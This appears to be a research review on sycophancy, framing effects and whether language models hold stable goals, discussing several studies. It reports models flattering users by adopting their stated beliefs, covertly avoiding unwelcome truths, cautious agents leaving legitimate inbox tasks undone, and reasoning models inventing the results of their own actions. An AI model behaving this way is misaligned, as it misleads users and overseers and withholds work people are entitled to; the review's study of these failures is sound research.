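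On average, the third party's belief shifted GPT-4o-mini's response by the equivalent of moving from 50% to about 58%, and the user's belief shifted it by the equivalent of moving from 50% to about 60%. The third party's belief hardly affected Llama 3.2 1B, but the user's belief had an effect equivalent to moving from 50% to 76%. The third party is an imperfect control, because users may know more than strangers about their own situation. Atwell and colleagues also point out that a user who quotes only one person's opinion may be hinting at their own.

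The second method compares the model's answers with Bayes' rule. The researchers asked each model how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it didn't. They used these figures to calculate the probability the model should have reached, then compared it with the one the model gave after also reading the user's belief. This works even for moral questions, where nobody can supply a correct answer, because it tests the model against its own figures.

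When a model had already overreacted to the evidence, a further shift towards the user's belief necessarily increased its error. When a model had underreacted, the user's belief usually brought its estimate closer to the benchmark, though not because the model had weighed the evidence any better.

More seriously, the benchmark includes the other evidence but leaves out the user's belief. It therefore gives the belief no weight, although Atwell and colleagues say that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence. A better benchmark would also ask the model how often users hold such a belief when it is true and when it is false.

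In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that sycophancy has less to do with pleasing the user than people usually suppose. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 factual questions along with a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

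It made little difference whether the prompt said that the user or only an independent grader would see the models' answers. If the models had been seeking approval, they should have yielded less when the user couldn't see the result. However, both versions of the prompt also said that only factual correctness would count towards the score, which may have weakened any motive to please the user.

### Correct inferences that lead to bad answers

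A man writes, "This chest pain is just stress, isn't it?" He clearly wants reassurance. But if his other symptoms suggest a heart attack, he needs to call an ambulance, and a model that comforts him instead has served him badly, even though it correctly inferred what he wanted. That inference can still help with the tone, so that the warning is calm and starts with what to do.

Patients may also need a correction they didn't ask for. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) contains 585 questions about cancer that rest on false assumptions. None of the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected the assumption more than 43% of the time. The questions are deliberately difficult, so models may do better on ordinary patients' questions.

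People in conversation often go along with what a speaker takes for granted, which linguists call accommodation. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) offers an explanation based on accommodation for why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

Other users choose their words to mislead. If a model gives nurses fuller answers about lethal doses, someone planning a poisoning has a reason to write like a nurse. As more people do this, wording becomes weaker evidence of who is asking. Leong's listeners learned to disregard a misleading speaker, but they had feedback that a model may never get in a single conversation. Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, study whether models can allow for a speaker's motives, for example when they read a sales pitch. For dangerous requests, it seems safer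 to choose a response that would be acceptable even if the user's story were false.

### Asking, stating an assumption or answering twice

When the user is honest but their aim is unclear, the assistant can avoid relying on a guess by asking what they want, stating its assumption, or answering under both readings. We can use the invented figures from the job example to compare these options.

When the user asked "Should I leave my job?", a plan for leaving was worth 8.6 if the assistant stated its assumption and the user could easily correct it. Asking first leads to an answer worth 10, so it is better only if the interruption takes away less than 1.4 of that value. Giving two full plans, one for leaving and one for staying, is also worth 10, minus the trouble of reading the one she doesn't need. That trouble may be small if each plan is a paragraph, but not if each is a long report.

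Asking can be a much bigger problem when nobody is there to reply. This may be one reason why agents with cautious instructions left nearly all the genuine tasks undone in the inbox test by Ahmed and colleagues.

There is better evidence on the downsides of making models challenge assumptions. In *Cancer-Myth*, extra instructions raised the correction rate to 80%, but the models then wrongly found false assumptions in 41% of 150 questions that had none, and their performance on other medical benchmarks fell by 10%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions rest on a false assumption. At these rates, a model would correct 80 of them and wrongly challenge 369 of the other 900.

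Knowing what the user wants doesn't help much with a question of fact. Asking a patient whether she hopes a treatment works won't tell the model what the trials found. A more promising approach is to answer a neutral version of the question first, then decide how to present the result. Kim and colleagues found that when the premise favoured a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% with a neutral question and 39% with a leading one. But they wrote the neutral questions in advance, so they didn't test whether a model could reliably rewrite a user's question itself.

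### The case for strict invariance

A simpler policy would require the same answer however a user phrases the question. Yun and colleagues treat this as the ideal for medical answers that rest on the same evidence. A pessimistic patient who gets a pessimistic answer may refuse a treatment that works, and she never sees the answer a more hopeful question would have produced.

The argument is just as strong in law. A statement is hearsay if someone made it outside court and a party is using it to prove that its contents are true, regardless of which answer the questioner suggests. For data analysis, *Intelligence Without Integrity* draws an analogy to a calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 because the user needs a 5, which we would call broken.

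Strict invariance is also easy to check, because an auditor doesn't have to find out how people with different aims choose their words. And a developer can't excuse a bias by inventing an inference to justify it.

The conclusion about the facts should not depend on how the question is put, but the rest of the answer may. Two lung cancer patients should hear the same survival figures, but they may need different recommendations if one of them dreads the operation. A lawyer who wants to keep a statement out of court needs a different draft from one who wants to get it in, although both should get the same assessment of whether it is hearsay.

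When a model evaluates work, inferring what the user wants mostly supports invariance. Someone who asks a model to grade 200 essays almost certainly wants the same standard for all of them. A model that infers this has a reason to ignore accidental differences in how the instructions describe that standard.

Even on factual questions, a model can become invariant to framing in the wrong way, by ignoring what people tell it. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the answer came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 98% of the time. In half of these questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5 sometimes kept a wrong answer after being given the right one.

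Instructions to be less sycophantic reduced both kinds of adoption. The researchers also set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero in two small open models. The models then deferred less to users but were also less likely to accept a correction from a reliable source.

Developers could check the facts in an answer separately from the rest of it. For example, they could have the model give its advice and the probability that a treatment works as separate outputs, and require that probability to stay the same when a patient only sounds more worried. They would also need to check that the probability still changes when the patient supplies a new test result.

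## What does sensitivity to wording show about a model's goals?

Suppose an assistant helps a user plan her exit whenever she asks "Should I leave my job?", and helps her improve the job she has whenever she asks "Should I keep my job?" Repeated runs have ruled out chance. At least four explanations fit these answers:

- The assistant has no stable goal. It has learned to associate "leave" with leaving, and no single aim connects the two answers.
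- It has a stable goal of serving her, and it uses her wording as evidence of which way she leans.
- It has a stable goal of winning her approval, and it gives the advice she seems to hope for.
- It has a stable goal that leaves the two answers unranked, so the wording can tip the choice without giving any reason for it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the user's situation and checking whether the gap between the two answers survives.

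| Explanation | She says she leans neither way | Leaving would clearly ruin her, but she doesn't want to hear it | Only her career coach will see the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stable goal | Gap may remain | Gap may remain | Gap may remain |
| Serving her | Mostly disappears | Disappears | Remains |
| Winning her approval | Mostly disappears | Remains | Disappears |
| Incomplete preferences | May remain | Disappears | May remain |

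The test by Shapira and colleagues in which the user couldn't see the answers resembles the last column, and its results are some evidence against approval as the model's goal. A real model may also fit more than one row, since people who rate answers during training probably reward both useful advice and pleasant advice.

"No stable goal", in the first row, is compatible with every result, so it is the hardest of the four explanations to refute. It becomes testable if a researcher names a particular bias. For example, a model that always recommends whatever the question mentions should show the gap in all three columns.

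### Preferences with gaps

The fourth explanation comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who use it to defend people whose choices change with the wording. Standard theories of rational choice assume completeness: for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An exact tie between two complicated options would be a coincidence, so one is nearly always better. On this view, anyone who chooses differently under two equally informative descriptions must have chosen badly at least once.

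McKenzie and colleagues see no good reason why rational people must have complete preferences. Completeness would require a person to have an exact price for everything, above which they prefer the money and below which they prefer the thing. But someone might value a hat at between $10 and $20 and have no view about whether it is worth $14.20.

We can adapt another of their examples to an assistant that chooses between drafts of a letter. Under its goal, a point of accuracy is worth between two and three points of readability, with no exact value specified. Draft A scores 5 for accuracy and 5 for readability. If draft B scores 4 and 6, A is better, because its extra point of accuracy is worth at least two points of readability and it scores only one point lower on readability. But if B scores 4 and 7.5, A scores 2.5 points lower on readability, which is within the range that its extra point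 of accuracy could be worth. The goal then doesn't rank the drafts, so an assistant that picks A after one wording and B after another hasn't made a mistake either time.

Preferences can also have gaps because a person's values conflict. McKenzie and colleagues cite Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must choose between leaving the country to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. He accepts both duties but has no principle for deciding between them. Similarly, someone facing the disease problem may want both to guarantee that some people survive and to give everyone a chance.

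The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a rational person with such a conflict should be able to look at the problem from each side and compare what they see. While the conflict is unresolved, different descriptions may bring different sides to mind and lead to different choices. McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic but caution that the theory of choice under conflict is far from settled, and that each framing effect would need its own argument. Bermúdez applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but doesn't use it to explain simple risky choices.

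Language models probably face many conflicts of this kind, because developers often train them to be helpful, honest and harmless at once. But Bermúdez is defending people who can move between perspectives. A model that considers only security after one wording, and only ambition after the other, may never have compared the two. Its answers would be easier to defend if they mentioned both, whichever wording the user chose.

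### The sweetening test

Indifference and a gap in preferences look the same in a single choice, because the wording can determine the choice in either case. Decision theorists tell them apart by making one option slightly better, which they call "sweetening" it.

Suppose the assistant counts a point of accuracy as worth 2.5 points of readability. Draft A scores 5 for accuracy and 5 for readability, and draft B scores 4 and 7.5, so both are worth 17.5. If B's readability rises to 7.6, the assistant should always choose B. But if a point of accuracy is worth anywhere from 2 to 3 points of readability, that improvement doesn't determine which draft is better. B is certain to be better only when its readability rises above 8.

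The same test would help interpret GPT-4o's choice between a car and $3,000, in which it picked whichever option was labelled "A". Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign of indifference. An exactly indifferent model should always take the money once the offer rises to $3,100, so if GPT-4o still picks whichever option is labelled "A", it wasn't exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000.

But a surface bias would also persist after a small improvement to one option. If being listed first is worth an extra $1,000 to a model, another $100 will rarely change its choice. Comparing $3,100 with $3,000 helps distinguish a surface bias from a goal that can't rank the car against the money, because even that goal should rank more money above less.

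| Explanation | $3,100 or the car | $3,100 or $3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact indifference between the car and $3,000 | Takes the money | Takes $3,100 |
| Car and money unranked | Order may decide | Takes $3,100 |
| First place is worth an extra $1,000 | Order decides | Takes whichever comes first |

A bias that operates only when options are hard to compare would also produce the middle row. This explanation is compatible with incomplete preferences, which explain why neither choice is a mistake but not why the model picks one option over the other. A surface bias could explain why it picks the one it does.

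Incomplete preferences can also lose a user money. An agent trading for a user might buy the car for $3,100 after one message and sell it for $3,000 after another. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, but together they lose the user $100. McKenzie and colleagues accept that individually harmless choices can be harmful together. They suggest that people avoid much of this harm by sticking to an arbitrary choice once they make it. A model with no memory of earlier conversations can't do this unless somebody gives it a record of its choices.

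### Can an intent be invented for any answer?

The strongest objection to explaining changed answers as inferences about what the user wants is that this could explain any result. In Payne's career scenario, models became more cautious under loss wording, which could be explained by saying they inferred that the user wanted security. If they had become bolder, someone could have said they inferred that a user who felt threatened wanted a way out.

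In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald judge such explanations by whether they make accurate predictions, whether they do so across many circumstances that we can specify independently, and whether the predictions are easy to derive. The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to apply but predicts very little, because we can tell when an apple wants to fall only by watching it. But if we say that a person wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy a cup, that she won't want another after drinking several, and that she may want one again tomorrow.

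An intent that a researcher invents after seeing the answer explains no more than the apple's desire does. Researchers therefore need to collect the data on requesters and record their prediction before they get the model's answers. They also need to decide in advance which answer suits which requester. Otherwise, even if the data show that a wording signals fear, they could count either reassurance or a stern warning as good service.

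Research on people shows how specific the predictions can be. Speakers usually describe containers by how full they are, so "half empty" is the less common phrase and should be the stronger clue to what the glass held before. McKenzie and colleagues report that listeners were more likely to infer that a "half-empty" glass had been full than that a "half-full" glass had been empty. But in the Japanese experiment by Honda and colleagues, "half empty" was the more common phrase, so "half full" was the stronger clue and listeners in that population should show the opposite pattern. Researchers can make this prediction before seeing the listeners' answers, and it could easily turn out to be wrong.

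The experiments on language models by Payne, by Zhang and colleagues, and by Sauter and Schirmer did not begin with data of this kind. Zhang and colleagues' results come closest, because Sher and McKenzie studied how speakers describe a research team. But people may word things differently when they ask a chatbot whether to have an operation.

### When does a model have the goal that explains its answers?

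If researchers do all this and the model's answers shift as predicted, they would have good evidence that a goal of serving the requester explains the shifts, but it wouldn't follow that the model has this goal. A goal of winning approval, or of answering like a good human adviser, would predict many of the same shifts. Some philosophers would also question whether a system can have a goal merely because the goal explains what it does.

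Interpretationists think a language model can have beliefs and desires. On their view, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat a system's desires as the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs as whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or human intelligence, and Lederman and Mahowald point out that many philosophers credit fish and spiders with beliefs and desires.

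Interpretationists look at behaviour as a whole, so a few wording effects need not matter much. Beliefs and desires don't explain why people shiver, make slips of the tongue or remember things that never happened, but they explain enough of people's other behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald apply the same reasoning to language models. Suppose a model invents the claim that a professor called Lu teaches at Harvard. It may still be useful to say that the model believes this, because that helps predict that it will also put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's further answers about Lu contradicted one another, attributing the belief would no longer be useful. If the model contradicted itself on every subject, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

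On this view, it matters how many wording effects a model shows and how much they change its choices. Zhang and colleagues' rewordings hardly ever reversed a model's advice, so a goal could still explain most of that advice. In Yin and colleagues' test with paint colours, an option's position decided nearly every choice at temperature zero, so a preference for particular colours would explain almost none of them.

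Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation produces a separate agent. On this view, a model playing chess wants to win, and that desire explains its moves even though the model has no interest in the poem it wrote yesterday.

This reply works well for chess, because one goal explains dozens of moves, but much less well for "leave" and "keep". If each wording creates a new agent whose desires match its one answer, those desires explain no more than the apple's do. The reply would be stronger if the agent that appeared after "leave" kept showing the same aim for the rest of the conversation, for example when the user asked about her pension.

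The other reply is that the model gives different answers because it has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the model may then say things it does not believe, so inconsistent answers could be evidence of lying rather than of having no beliefs. But an assistant that infers what users want may give two patients different advice and be sincere both times, if it believes they want different things. Lying is a better explanation when the answers conflict about a fact, such as the death rate of an operation.

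Goldstein and Levinstein don't reach a firm conclusion. They are impressed by coding agents that break a job into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But they note that users set these agents' goals, and that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt.

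Representationalists, including Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, require more than an explanation of behaviour, because they think a belief or desire is an internal state that plays the right part in producing what the system does. Even if a model passed every test of intent inference, researchers would still have to find a state inside it that represents what the user wants and show that this state guides its answers across many wordings. Goldstein and Levinstein think this question may be easier to settle for models than for people, because researchers can inspect a model's internal activity far more closely.

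### How consistent are models overall?

If a model's goals depend on its behaviour as a whole, studies of consistency in other settings are relevant. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, choose one task from each pair and then do it. The researchers randomised the order of the options and estimated each model's position bias so that they could remove it from their measure of the model's preferences.

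The models still had strong preferences. In a set of 200 Quora-style questions, all 20 models tended to avoid requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations. Nearly all of them liked "leisure" questions best, which the researchers had written to elicit the sort of text that models produce when they can write about anything. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was usually large enough that it would pick the favourite about 97% of the time.

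Wang and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. More capable models had fewer cycles (*r* = −0.67 for the Quora-style questions). Part of this trend comes from position bias, because the researchers counted cycles in the raw choices. When they left out the six models with the strongest bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. For a set of professional tasks, the correlation among the 13 less biased models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

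They prefer the results for all the models because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for measuring how orderly a model's choices are, but less so for judging whether the model has a goal, since a strong position bias can produce cycles in a model that otherwise ranks the tasks consistently.

The study shows that models choose consistently among different tasks, but not that they would make the same choices if someone reworded the tasks. It also gives some support to the approval explanation, because models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear. They would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, since the model avoids the unwelcome truth by answering something else. But a model that cared about people's feelings might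 do the same without wanting anyone's approval.

*Mind the Gap* shows that the match between a model's stated values and its choices can depend heavily on how it is measured. The researchers asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then looked at which values the models favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to choose one option in both tasks, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, it was about 0.2, but it rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, because this removed pairs on which it had no clear preference. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below.

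A researcher could therefore find either a fairly stable set of values or almost none in the same model. The low correlations are weak evidence that the values are missing, because the correlations rest on the few dilemmas in which a model still picked a side. The sweetening test would help show whether "depends" reflects incomplete preferences, because a model that doesn't rank the two sides should still answer "depends" after a small improvement to one of them.

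The researchers also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This often made the match worse, and did so consistently for Claude models. If the rankings described goals the models already had, including them should not have made the match much worse.

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, similarly found that results depended on method when they gave models a way to end a conversation. Three open models left between 0.28% and 32% of real conversations, depending on the model and on whether it could leave by using a tool, writing a set phrase or answering a direct question. The order in which the direct question presented leaving and continuing also affected the results.

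A final kind of evidence concerns how hard models work towards a goal that someone gives them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had eight models build towers from blocks. They first tested the separate skills involved, such as estimating a block's height from unreliable measurements, and used the results to predict how well each model could do if it tried its best. Their measure is:

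goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) / (best result the model's skills allow − result of random choices)

For example, suppose the aim is to build a tall tower. Random choices would give 15 cm, and the model's skills would allow 19 cm. If the model builds 18 cm, it scores 0.75. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

Most of the models scored below 1 on some tasks. All of the models took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger job, and they often built worse towers as a result. But the ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The study is from spring 2025, and none of the eight models is current. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length, but these often made up the results of their own actions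 and were hard to assess.

Wording had a moderate effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they said "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". This is weak evidence against a stable goal, because someone who says the answer doesn't matter has given the model a good reason to make less effort. It is harder to explain why the model still performed well below its ability when encouraged. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training may have given models other aims that compete with the task, such as keeping their answers short.

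The experiments measured only how well models pursue the goal in the prompt. A model that reliably adopts whatever goal it is given might have a lasting aim of serving the person who wrote the prompt, or it might be a new agent each time, with no goal until somebody supplies one.
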